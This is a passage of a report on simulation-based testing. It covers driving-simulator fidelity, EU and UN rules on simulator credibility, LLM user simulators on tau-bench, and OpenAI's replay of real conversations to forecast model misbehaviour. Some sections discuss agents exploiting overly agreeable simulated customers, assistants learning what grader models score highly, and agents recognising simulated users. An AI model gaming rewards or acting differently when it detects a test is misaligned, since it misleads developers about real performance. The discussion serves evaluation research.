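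*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares virtual tests of driving software with physical ones and reports a measurable gap between them, which casts doubt on whether a virtual result holds for a physical car. It also cites earlier evidence against an even simpler test, checking a network's steering predictions on stored images. Two networks with similar prediction errors can drive very differently, because small errors add up once the car acts on them.

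Inconsistency within one simulator is called flakiness. Amini, Naseri and Nejati have studied it in driving simulators, and *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its simulated tests were flaky. Flakiness at that rate would hardly affect an average score, but in a search for rare failures, spurious failures can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a policy really fails in one scene in 10,000, and the simulator produces a spurious failure in one scene in 100. A test of 10,000 scenes would then produce about 101 failures, only one of them real.

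Rerunning those 101 scenes takes little compute and removes most of the spurious failures. The usual remedy, discarding every test whose result changes, is riskier because it can also discard near misses. A car that clears an obstacle by a few centimetres may pass on one run and fail on the next because of tiny differences in timing. The changing result is then a sign that the car has almost no margin.

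Another remedy is to combine simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tested lane-keeping software in two general-purpose simulators and gave priority to failures that occurred in both. The pair predicted failures better than either simulator alone. The experiment checked these predictions against a digital twin of the vehicle, so it does not establish how well the pair would predict failures on a road.

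Counting only the failures that appear in both simulators reduces false alarms but misses more real failures. Suppose each simulator reproduces 80% of the real failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe scenes, and their errors are independent. Both will then flag 64% of the real failures and 1% of the safe scenes, while at least one will flag 96% of the real failures and 19% of the safe scenes. A developer who has time to repair only a few defects should start with those that appear in both simulators, but one who is deciding whether to release a car should investigate every failure that appears in either. Because simulators often share simplifications, their errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so clean results from both are weaker evidence of safety than these figures suggest.

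### When a result is informative

A failure found in simulation is worth acting on if it recurs when the tester reruns the scene and if everything in the scene could happen on a road. Almost all of the Waymax collisions failed the second condition or were hard to blame on the policy, so someone has to look at the individual cases. If a failure depends on how the car brakes or steers, the tester can try to reproduce it on a test track with virtual traffic, as in Feng and colleagues' study. A failure that depends on how a person would react is harder to confirm, and the best available check is to see whether it persists with several models of human drivers.

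The conclusion a tester can draw from finding no failures depends on how they chose the runs. If the runs followed the simulator's natural mix of conditions, N runs without a failure support the claim that the failure rate in that simulator is below about 3/N. An adversarial search that finds no failures doesn't support such a bound, because it may have missed the conditions that cause them.

If a simulator can reproduce 70% of the ways a policy fails on the road, and a search finds 90% of those, the search finds 63% of the total and misses 37%. Even a perfect search would miss 30%. A developer with cars already on the road can estimate the overall share found by checking what fraction of the failures there the search had found before they happened.

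## What vehicle regulators require of simulated evidence

Before a manufacturer can sell a driverless vehicle in the European Union, a national authority must approve the vehicle's design (type-approval), and some of the evidence may come from simulation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the manufacturer to choose a tolerance for how far the simulator may differ from reality and to justify it for the purpose of the test, but sets no figure of its own.

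The same regulation is much more specific about the vehicle than about simulators. In physical tests, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h and a lead vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² or more. It must not make an emergency stop harder than 5 m/s² for a harmless object such as a manhole lid. Part 4 of Annex III, which covers simulators, contains no comparable figures.

### Where the European and UN rules stand in late 2026

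*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 to add requirements for automated valet parking, in which a vehicle drives itself to a parking space at no more than 30 km/h. The amendment is meant to let manufacturers sell such vehicles in unlimited numbers, whereas the earlier scheme for driverless vehicles allowed 1,500 registrations per type per year. The amendment does not change the rules on simulators.

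The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts a forum that writes vehicle rules for countries well beyond Europe. In 2021 it presented the New Assessment/Test Method (NATM), which combines simulation, track tests, road tests, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in use. Each method is meant to cover weaknesses in the others. NATM and the guidelines that followed it were advice to regulators. UNECE's *ADS* (2024), a working paper, proposed making the advice on virtual testing binding.

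The forum adopted two binding texts on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One is a UN Regulation, listed as number 185 in UNECE (2026), mainly for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries with other systems can also adopt. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026 as the date of entry into force. That seems early for Regulation 185, because its treaty normally gives countries six months to object.

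In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail criteria (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The provisions on simulation are still detailed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, complained that the draft's rules in some cases covered the qualifications of individual staff, yet gave no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. A late proposal, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), added a duty to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, the set of linked programs that produces the results.

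The UN approach may give simulation a larger part in official checks than EU law does. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), an explanatory proposal, states that an assessor may use virtual tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims if the tests are within the toolchain's scope and capability. Under the EU regulation, the authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, which simulation cannot replace.

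Guidance on applying the UN rules, which covers simulator credibility, was still a draft in spring 2026. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), a revised version was planned for a meeting in mid-September.

### How the credibility assessment works

Part 4 of the EU regulation distinguishes two checks of the simulator. Verification determines whether the program correctly implements its specifications and mathematical models. Validation determines how accurately the simulator represents the real world for its intended use. A program that applies dry-road friction in the rain could fail validation but pass verification, since it may still solve its equations correctly. Part 4 uses the term "ADS validation" (ADS stands for automated driving system) for a separate check of the vehicle's driving, which corresponds to validating the policy.

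The manufacturer first states the purpose of the simulated test and the simulator's assumptions and limits. It must also justify its tolerance at this stage. The level of scrutiny then depends on the danger to people if the simulator is wrong and on how strongly its results influence the driving system. Some tools need the full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides about those in between.

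The manufacturer must also keep every version of the toolchain that produced evidence for approval, and be able to trace each result to the version and settings used. It documents the data used to validate the simulator, including their quality and coverage, and how it fitted the simulator's parameters to data. If the simulator contains random elements, the manufacturer must measure how much results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly, so that an assessor can examine a failure that might not recur in a new run.

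A team that doesn't know a simulator's limits can draw wrong conclusions from it, even if the simulator is sound. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the people who validate the simulator and the people who use it have suitable training, following ISO 9001 (a general standard for quality management) or something similar. The statement that the authority "may not substitute its judgment" on the team's expertise "with that of the manufacturer" is badly worded, because it could mean either that the authority must not overrule the manufacturer or that it must not simply accept the manufacturer's view.

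Verification has three parts:

1. Code verification looks for errors in logic and arithmetic, for example by comparing results with problems that have exact solutions. It also includes a search for combinations of inputs that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic.
2. Calculation verification estimates numerical errors. If a simulator computes a vehicle's position 100 times a second, computing it 200 times a second should hardly change the path.
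3. Sensitivity analysis changes the parameters slightly to find those with the most influence on the result. The manufacturer must take particular care in measuring and fitting them.

To validate a simulator, the manufacturer chooses which quantities to compare with physical tests, a statistical measure of agreement, and a threshold for that measure. Suggested quantities include detection rates, positions and speeds over time, and when braking begins. The manufacturer may validate one or more of the vehicle model, the sensor models and the integrated system. It must then estimate the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, parameters and structure, and calculate how much the final results could vary. If they could vary a lot, it must allow a safety margin when using them.

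All this goes into a "simulation handbook", which the manufacturer keeps up to date for as long as it uses the simulator. The authority must assess the documents and may also run physical tests of the complete toolchain. The outcome is an "envelope", the range of conditions in which simulated results can count as evidence.

Applying such general rules takes some interpretation. From October 2022, the Dutch vehicle authority, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Siemens, which sells simulation software, worked through each step for automated valet parking. The Joint Research Centre's guidance has an appendix on the credibility assessment.

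### Example: keeping a bus in its lane in the rain

Suppose a driverless bus runs on a fixed route at up to 80 km/h, in rain of up to 10 mm an hour. The bus is 2.5 metres wide and the lanes are 3.5 metres, so it has half a metre to spare on each side when centred. A policy trained by reinforcement learning steers it using camera images. The manufacturer wants to test the policy in simulation on combinations of bends, traffic and rain that would be hard to arrange on a track.

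The physical lane-keeping test is compulsory whatever the simulation results. It must last at least five minutes, use both a car and a motorcycle as the other vehicle, and include a lead vehicle that swerves within the lane and another vehicle driving close alongside. The regulation requires tests in different environmental conditions but does not specify how much rain. The manufacturer must show by other means that the bus remains under control in rain that the tests did not include, and a validated simulator could help.

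Validating that simulator would take separate comparisons with reality. The regulation leaves their design to the manufacturer, but a reasonable set might look like this:

| Part of the simulator | Real test | Quantities to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres, steering and brakes | Bends and stops on a wet track with measured friction | Sideways acceleration, path, stopping distance |
| Camera and lane detection | Drives through measured rain, by day and by night | Share of lane markings detected at each distance, length of gaps in detection |
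| Complete system | Paired trials with the same bends, speeds and rain | Distance from the lane centre over time, moment at which steering begins |

Sensitivity analysis would show where to concentrate the effort. Taking a bend of 250-metre radius at 80 km/h requires a sideways acceleration of about 2 m/s², and therefore a friction coefficient of about 0.2. Wet asphalt normally provides much more, so a moderate error in simulated friction would hardly matter. A delay in seeing the bend matters more. If the bend begins abruptly and the bus steers half a second late, it drifts ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 metres, which is half its spare room. The simulated rain therefore has to obscure lane markings about as often and for about as long as real rain does.

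The tolerance depends on how close the bus comes to the line. If its largest simulated deviation is 0.30 metres, 0.20 metres remain between the bus and the line. A simulator that may understate deviations by up to 0.15 metres is accurate enough to support the claim that the bus stays in its lane, but one that may understate them by up to 0.25 metres is not. For a shuttle 2 metres wide with the same simulated deviation, either simulator would be accurate enough.

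Part 4 does not prescribe a number of physical runs. For 95% confidence that the simulator's error exceeds the tolerance in no more than 5% of runs, the manufacturer would need 59 paired trials under representative conditions, all with errors within the tolerance (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05).

The validated range would exclude rain heavier than the tested intensity. It would also exclude standing water deep enough to lift the tyres off the road, spray from lorries, and headlights reflected on a wet road at night, unless the paired trials had included them. A different camera would need new comparisons.

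One requirement in Part 4 is hard to reconcile with these limits. The validation scenarios must be sufficient for the toolchain to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". Tests in light rain cannot establish this for a cloudburst. The requirement makes more sense for new bends and traffic under conditions similar to those tested, and the envelope would apply in the same way.

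### Should the law set a number?

The best argument against a fixed tolerance is that an error that is harmless in one test can reverse the result of another, as the bus and the shuttle show. Part 4 gives the variety of driving systems and simulators as the reason for a general, risk-based framework. A tolerance strict enough for a narrow lane would exclude simulators that are adequate for a wide one, and a tolerance in metres for lane position would be meaningless for the share of pedestrians detected.

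Compulsory physical tests provide protection beyond the tolerance. The manufacturer must also report critical accidents without delay and show every year that performance on the road is consistent with what it demonstrated before approval. These reporting requirements could reveal that a simulator had overestimated performance, but only after the vehicles had carried passengers.

The argument against this flexibility is that the manufacturer, which wants approval, chooses the scenarios, the measure and the threshold. The regulation refers to a "correlation threshold" without specifying a formula. The Pearson correlation, for instance, would be just as high if the simulator halved every deviation. The bus that deviated by 0.30 metres in simulation would then deviate by 0.60 metres on the road, which would put it outside its lane. An assessor should notice such an obvious error, but a narrow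 choice of scenarios is harder to spot.

The order of the steps offers some protection, because the manufacturer is supposed to define the threshold during its analysis, before the validation results are in. Part 4 does not require the manufacturer to submit the threshold to the authority at that stage, though an authority could ask for this. The authority could also ask for simulated predictions of the compulsory physical tests before it witnesses them, which would check the simulator with little extra work.

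The procedure suits simulators built from equations better than learned ones. This is clearest in the general EU rules on virtual testing, which the regulation refers to. Annex VIII to Regulation (EU) 2018/858, *Conditions for the Use of Virtual Testing Methods*, lists a structure model, boundary conditions and load assumptions among the elements of a virtual test. Engineers use these to calculate whether a vehicle part will bend or break.

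Part 4 defines a model broadly enough to include a neural network, but some of its checks are much less useful for one. A world model that generates camera images of rain has no exact solution to compare with. Engineers can learn how a friction coefficient affects the results by changing it by 10%, but changing one of the network's millions of weights by 10% reveals almost nothing about rain. Searching all combinations of inputs for unrealistic behaviour is also impractical when the input is a sequence of images. Other steps still work well, including tracking versions, recording where data came from and comparing outputs with real drives that the developer did not use in training. The regulation also suggests comparing different modelling approaches, which could reveal the kind of disagreement between simulators that researchers have found in driving tests.

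Part 4 ties its documents to releases of the simulator and lets the manufacturer reuse results from earlier assessments, but it does not require new paired trials whenever a learned policy changes. A retrained steering policy might start to depend on how simulated raindrops look. The unchanged simulator would then overestimate the policy's performance, as Ranawaka and colleagues' simulator did for robot-arm policies trained in it.

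Validating the camera and the vehicle separately would not reveal this. The regulation permits validating the parts separately, but elsewhere requires evidence that the simulator's outcomes correlate with physical tests. For a learned policy, the sensible reading is that at least some paired trials should include the complete system and the current policy.

### The position in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority approves a design before sale. Federal safety standards must by law be objective and measurable, so that manufacturers can determine for themselves whether a vehicle complies. This system is poorly suited to requiring manufacturers to justify a simulator's tolerance to an assessor.

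The United States is a party to the treaty behind the global technical regulation but not to the approval system behind Regulation 185. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that once the forum establishes a global regulation, each country in the treaty is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it. A country that cannot do so tells the forum why. The rules on simulation therefore do not bind American manufacturers until the United States adopts them domestically.

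The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the global regulation but wanted changes before any adoption in American law. On simulation, it objected to the rules on staff and internal processes and to the lack of a clear benchmark for sufficient validation. Removing those rules would give manufacturers more freedom, while adding a benchmark would give them less. The Alliance asked for requirements that depend on the risk and the type of vehicle, but it proposed no figure for how closely simulation must match reality, so someone would still have to decide how accurate a simulator must be for each use.

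## Language-model agents tested on simulated customers

A simulator for testing an agent that answers customers' messages has to hold a conversation, whereas the simulated drivers in a test of a self-driving car only have to steer, accelerate and brake. Developers usually use a second language model, prompted to play the customer, as the user simulator.

tau-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a widely used test of this kind. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A test runs as follows:

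1. The user simulator receives a private instruction. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but will exchange only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard.
2. The agent receives the company's rules and a set of tools for looking up and changing records in a database. It does not see the customer's instruction.
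3. The agent and the simulator exchange messages until the simulator ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the final database with the expected one and checks that the agent gave any information the task required. The agent passes only if both are right.

The database and tools behave much like a real company's. The simulated customer is the part most likely to be unrepresentative. Three studies from 2026 compared simulated customers with people.

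### People in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer, with three people for each of the 165 tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer, four of them specially trained to imitate users or write like people.

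In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if available, the order number. The human participant typed only the name and postcode, without a full sentence. The participant later could not say which order the purifier belonged to, and the conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the customer, it answered the same question in full sentences and wrote that it did not remember the order number. It finished in three turns and thanked the agent.

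To measure such differences, the researchers counted words and patterns in the customers' messages. The counts cover four areas: style, how customers release information, how they clarify things, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each count becomes a score from 0 to 100:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the simulator's rate and H is the rate among people. The table applies the formula to some of the published rates for GPT-4o.

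| Share of customer's turns that | People | GPT-4o | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The formula can give a very low score for a small difference when the behaviour is rare. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of turns and one simulator never did, which gives a score of 0. The same simulator was polite in 44% of turns and people in 11%, a far larger difference, yet it scores 40 for politeness. The reaction measures are also approximate, because they count angry or accusing words anywhere in the conversation, not just after the agent makes a mistake.

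Zhou and colleagues average the four areas with two other measures, agreement on the agent's success rate and agreement in rating the conversation, to get the User-Sim Index. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some. The researchers attribute this to the simulated customers, who volunteer what the agent needs and stay cooperative when it makes mistakes. The true difference may be larger, because the researchers kept only the human conversations that a GPT-5 judge considered faithful to the instructions. This probably removed some of the confused or careless participants an agent would struggle with most.

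A simulator that behaves less like a person can still give a more accurate success rate. To compare success rates, the researchers sorted tasks into five bands of difficulty and averaged the differences between simulated and human results:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) | p_sim(b) − p_human(b) |

Here n_b is the number of tasks in band b, N is the total number of tasks, and p is the agent's success rate in that band. This expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.119 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.081 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error was the same as the error between groups of people, but it had the fourth-lowest User-Sim Index of the 31 models. A developer who wants to know how often an agent will succeed should therefore choose a simulator by its calibration error rather than the combined index.

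Simulators also rate agents more generously than people do. After each conversation, participants rated the agent, and the researchers had language models rate it too. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%, though it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

### Faults in the benchmark itself

An audit had already found faults in tau-bench's tasks and scoring. A conversation passes only if the final database exactly matches one expected state, so an agent can fail even if it finds another acceptable solution. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and a third of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their judgments can also be wrong, because a customer who cannot see the database may not notice that the agent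 changed the wrong order.

The researchers used the same tasks and scoring for people and simulators so that the faults would affect both. This makes the comparison fairer, but the faults may not affect both equally. If people solve the tasks in more varied ways than simulators do, they will more often reach an acceptable result that the scoring program rejects, which would make the agent look worse with people than it is.

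### Whom the simulated customer resembles

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The Americans were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. Most of the nine groups had about 40 people, and each person completed four of 18 shop tasks. The agent was always GPT-4o, chosen partly because it came out before tau-bench, so its training data could not have included the tasks. The researchers removed names and personality traits from the instructions.

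The first experiment varied only the simulator, on all 115 shop tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of simulator can change the result by nearly nine percentage points, enough to reverse a close comparison between agents tested on different simulators.

On the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American customers and 50% with GPT-4o simulating the customer. These averages are close only because larger errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people but never with the simulator. On a group of moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 39% of the time with people and 60% with the simulator. The calibration error was 15.1 points.

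Part of this error comes from how the researchers defined difficulty. They classed a task as hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs, but a task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of producing five failures. Even a perfect simulator would therefore appear to underestimate success on the hardest tasks. This explains the drop from 60% to 39% less easily, but that drop is based on only three tasks.

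| Group | Agent's success with people | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |

The simulator was least accurate for AAVE speakers, especially those aged 35 to 54 (21.6 points), and for Indian participants. With about 27 conversations per difficulty level in a group of 40 people, chance alone would produce an error of around 7 points, so the differences among the three countries mean little. The gap between the two American groups is more reliable because each had over 100 people, but it can't be attributed to dialect alone, since the groups also differed in race.

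The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who had caused each failure. With simulated customers, the agent alone was responsible in 49% of cases and the customer alone in 40%. With people, the agent alone was responsible in 24% and the customer alone in 62%. A developer who studied only simulated failures would underestimate how often an agent has to deal with a customer's misunderstanding. However, some of the participants' mistakes may have come from role-playing, since they had to remember written instructions about what they wanted, and real customers do not.

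### Sounding like a customer and deciding like one

Participants in both studies were assigned goals, but real customers can lose interest, which matters a great deal when the agent is selling something. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) distinguishes communicative fidelity (sounding like a customer) from decision fidelity (deciding like one).

Chen's data come from a Chinese matchmaking service whose AI sales agent exchanges messages with customers, mostly parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Of the 2,790 conversations, 793 led to a confirmed payment. Chen took 374 conversations, stopped each at up to three points, and had a language model write the customer's next message, given the conversation so far and a description of the customer. A second model classified both this message and the real one on a five-step scale: resisting, exploring, engaging, considering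 and deciding. Because the real and simulated customers replied to the same history, the agent's behaviour could not explain a difference between them.

On average, the simulated replies overstated customers' interest by 0.40 of a step for those who did not buy, but by only 0.09 of a step for those who eventually bought. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of real replies were classified as resisting, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, while the share classified as considering the offer was 21.9% for real replies and 40.1% for simulated ones. For instance, where a real parent wrote only that they were busy, the simulated parent asked the price. The share classified as deciding to buy was 4.3% for both.

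Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. The bias for non-buyers fell to 0.10 of a step, but buyers now seemed 0.19 of a step less interested than they were. The difference between the two groups' biases hardly changed (0.29 instead of 0.30). Chen concludes that the simulator learned to act uninterested without learning which customers should be uninterested.

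That conclusion may set too high a standard for a simulator. A customer may have reasons for not buying that never appear in the conversation. Among conversations that are identical up to some point, half of the customers might then refuse and never buy, while the other half ask the price and buy. A simulator that refused half the time would be as accurate as possible, yet it would seem too interested compared with the non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the buyers. The instructed simulator's errors follow this pattern. Also, about half of the customers in Chen's sample were buyers, whereas 72% of the service's customers did not buy. With the real mix, the average bias is about 0.31 of a step for the original simulator and 0.02 for the instructed one.

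The instruction may therefore have helped more than Chen allows, although a small average error can hide larger ones in particular situations. The study cannot show whether simulated customers stop replying when they should, because it compared replies only at points where the real customer had replied. It also relied on a language model's classifications, which nobody had checked against human ones, though a classifier from another company gave a similar result.

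### Training against an agreeable customer

The uninstructed simulator's errors were concentrated after certain kinds of messages from the agent. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real customers' replies were classified as considering the offer, compared with 75.2% of simulated customers' replies. After a neutral question, the rates were almost the same (3.5% and 4.7%).

This is a serious problem for reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent earns a reward whenever a customer considers the offer, and it can either make a pitch or give advice that works on 60% of customers, real or simulated. A pitch works on 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones, so training in simulation would teach the agent to pitch even though advice works better on real customers. A test on the same simulated customers would then show a 75% success rate. This is simulator exploitation, as with the robot that slid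 along walls, but here the flaw is that the simulated customers are too patient. Chen trained no agent, so this danger is inferred from how the simulated customers replied.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small language model as general-purpose assistants, varying only the simulated user between copies. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Two other language models graded each conversation and supplied the reward.

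The researchers then had 283 people work on a piece of writing with two of the assistants at a time and choose the better reply at each turn. They also tested every assistant with several simulators, including one trained on a separate set of human messages that none of the assistants had encountered in training.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the separate human-trained simulator | People preferred it to the untrained assistant |
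|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% of the time |
| Trained with a human-trained simulator | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% of the time |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points when the same simulator played the user, but people could not tell that the assistant had improved. The same two models graded the conversations in training and in this test, so some of the gain may have come from learning what those models scored highly rather than from exploiting the simulated user. Either way, a developer who had tested only with the training simulator would have reported a large improvement that people did not notice.

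Training against simulated users can still produce real gains. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes UserRL, a project that trained a mid-sized model on simulated users in tasks such as persuasion and travel planning. The model outperformed proprietary ones, and tests with people confirmed this.

Timothy B. Lee argues in the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that, because of the gap between simulation and reality, AI will transform most office work more slowly than many expect. He writes that robots learned to walk in simulation because a floor doesn't react, but that hammering a nail is much harder to simulate. Programming and mathematics are like walking, because a computer can reproduce the task exactly and check the answer. Most other professions involve dealing with people and the wider world, which Lee considers almost impossible to simulate.

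Lee's argument is about training and does not depend on how the result is tested. The studies of simulated customers support his premise that people are hard to imitate. They support his conclusion less clearly, because Suh and colleagues' better simulator was imperfect but still produced an assistant that people preferred.

### Attempts to make simulated customers more realistic

The easiest remedy is a better prompt, but the results have been mixed. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, ask questions, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% among people. The User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The share of turns containing a dash also rose,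 from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% among people. An agent might recognise a simulated customer by such a habit, which would add the problem of evaluation awareness.

Seshadri and colleagues tried a narrower instruction, telling the simulator to use polite expressions only once or twice in a conversation. This reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a name and a city from the participant's country reduced the error by 7.9 points for India, barely changed it for Nigeria and increased it by 8.6 for Kenya. A prompt that works for one group therefore needs to be tested separately for each of the others.

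Personas did help in Suh and colleagues' training experiment. The researchers compared the assistants on 1,024 real conversations. Each assistant wrote the last reply, and language models judged it against a checklist. The assistant trained with the plain role-playing simulator beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Starting each simulated conversation with a real user's first message raised this win rate to 59.9%, and adding personas, such as an impatient user, raised it to 61.3%. Training the simulator on human messages gave a win rate of 68.4%. Using a larger model made little difference for the role-playing simulator, but raised the win rate to 75.0% for the simulator trained on human messages.

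Suh and colleagues suggest that a more capable model writes more fluently but does not play a user better, because fluency does not make its messages more typical of people. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) found a similar result. When a judge model rated how human the simulated messages seemed, GPT-5 did little better than a much smaller model without special training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the small model for passing as the real user worked better.

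Training simulators specially to play customers has not always helped on tau-bench. The four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the User-Sim Index, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with people. The researchers think this is because the simulators struggled to follow a complicated instruction. One of the four sometimes began the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

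A newer simulator seems to do better. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained it on human conversations, people's accounts of what they were thinking as they wrote, and 13 kinds of awkward behaviour, such as changing the requirements partway through. They report that an agent using GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of tau-bench conversations with people, and in 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading general-purpose models played the customer. With simulators trained to play the customer, including their own, the success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with people.

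Zhou and colleagues obtained exactly the same figure, 63.6%, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues took their figure from that result, part of the apparent inflation comes from comparing an older agent with a newer one. Phan and colleagues also trained some agents against their own simulator and others against GPT-5.5, then tested both groups on nine other simulators. The agents trained against their own simulator did better on all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. This is good evidence that those agents had not merely adapted to one simulated user, but no people took part in the test.

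### Choosing between two agents

As with robot arms, a simulator that overstates every agent's success could still rank the better agent higher. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer, makes this point in the Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* and proposes comparing several pairs of versions of an agent to see whether the version that does better in simulation also does better in real conversations.

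Neither tau-bench study can show whether simulators rank agents as people would, because each had people talk to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the order of five simulators stayed largely the same, but this result compares simulators rather than agents.

The closest evidence comes from Suh and colleagues' tests of three assistants. Both simulators in the table above ranked the best assistant first, so a developer using either would have chosen correctly. But the role-playing simulator scored the two trained assistants almost equally, at 88.5 and 88.7, while people preferred the second in 57.3% of direct comparisons. The human-trained simulator separated them by nearly 10 points. It also scored the first trained assistant 12 points above the untrained one, a difference people did not notice. Three assistants on writing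 tasks are too few to show that simulators rank customer-service agents correctly.

Tests with an agreeable simulated customer are most likely to miss differences between agents in the skills that the customer makes unnecessary. If the customer volunteers the order number, an agent that knows how to ask for it has no advantage over one that doesn't. Agents that differ mainly in how accurately they use the database should be easier to rank, because the customer's behavior matters less.

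Checking a close ranking with people is expensive because it takes many conversations. The 495 human conversations in Zhou and colleagues' study measure one agent's success rate to within about 4 percentage points either way. Testing a second agent with as many conversations would measure the difference between the two only to within about 6 points, assuming that the conversations were independent. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents widely in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and a range of difficulty. With far fewer than 495 conversations per agent, this check could confirm a large lead but not a narrow one. A company whose agent is already in use can also gather evidence by replaying conversations with real customers.

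## Replaying real conversations to predict a language model's failures

A company whose language model is already in use has a record of what real people ask it, so it can test the next model without simulating its users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI places an unreleased model in the middle of old ChatGPT conversations and lets it write the next reply. OpenAI then measures how often these replies break a rule to predict how often the model will misbehave after release.

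The procedure, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The researchers draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the instructions for grading each one, and record the share of replies that the grader flags. These shares are the forecasts.
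5. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two sets of rates.

This test is representative because it uses users' real requests, typing errors and changes of subject, in their natural proportions. A hand-written test includes only what its writers thought of, usually in proportions chosen to provoke failures.

The replay stops after one reply, before the user would have to react, so it avoids the problem that recorded traffic causes in driving tests. But stopping there leaves out failures that develop over several exchanges with the new model, because the old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation. Williams and colleagues simulated further turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. The model's tools, such as a web browser, also have to work in the replay as they do in ChatGPT, and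 simulating them turned out to be the weaker part of the simulation.

### Forecasts for four releases

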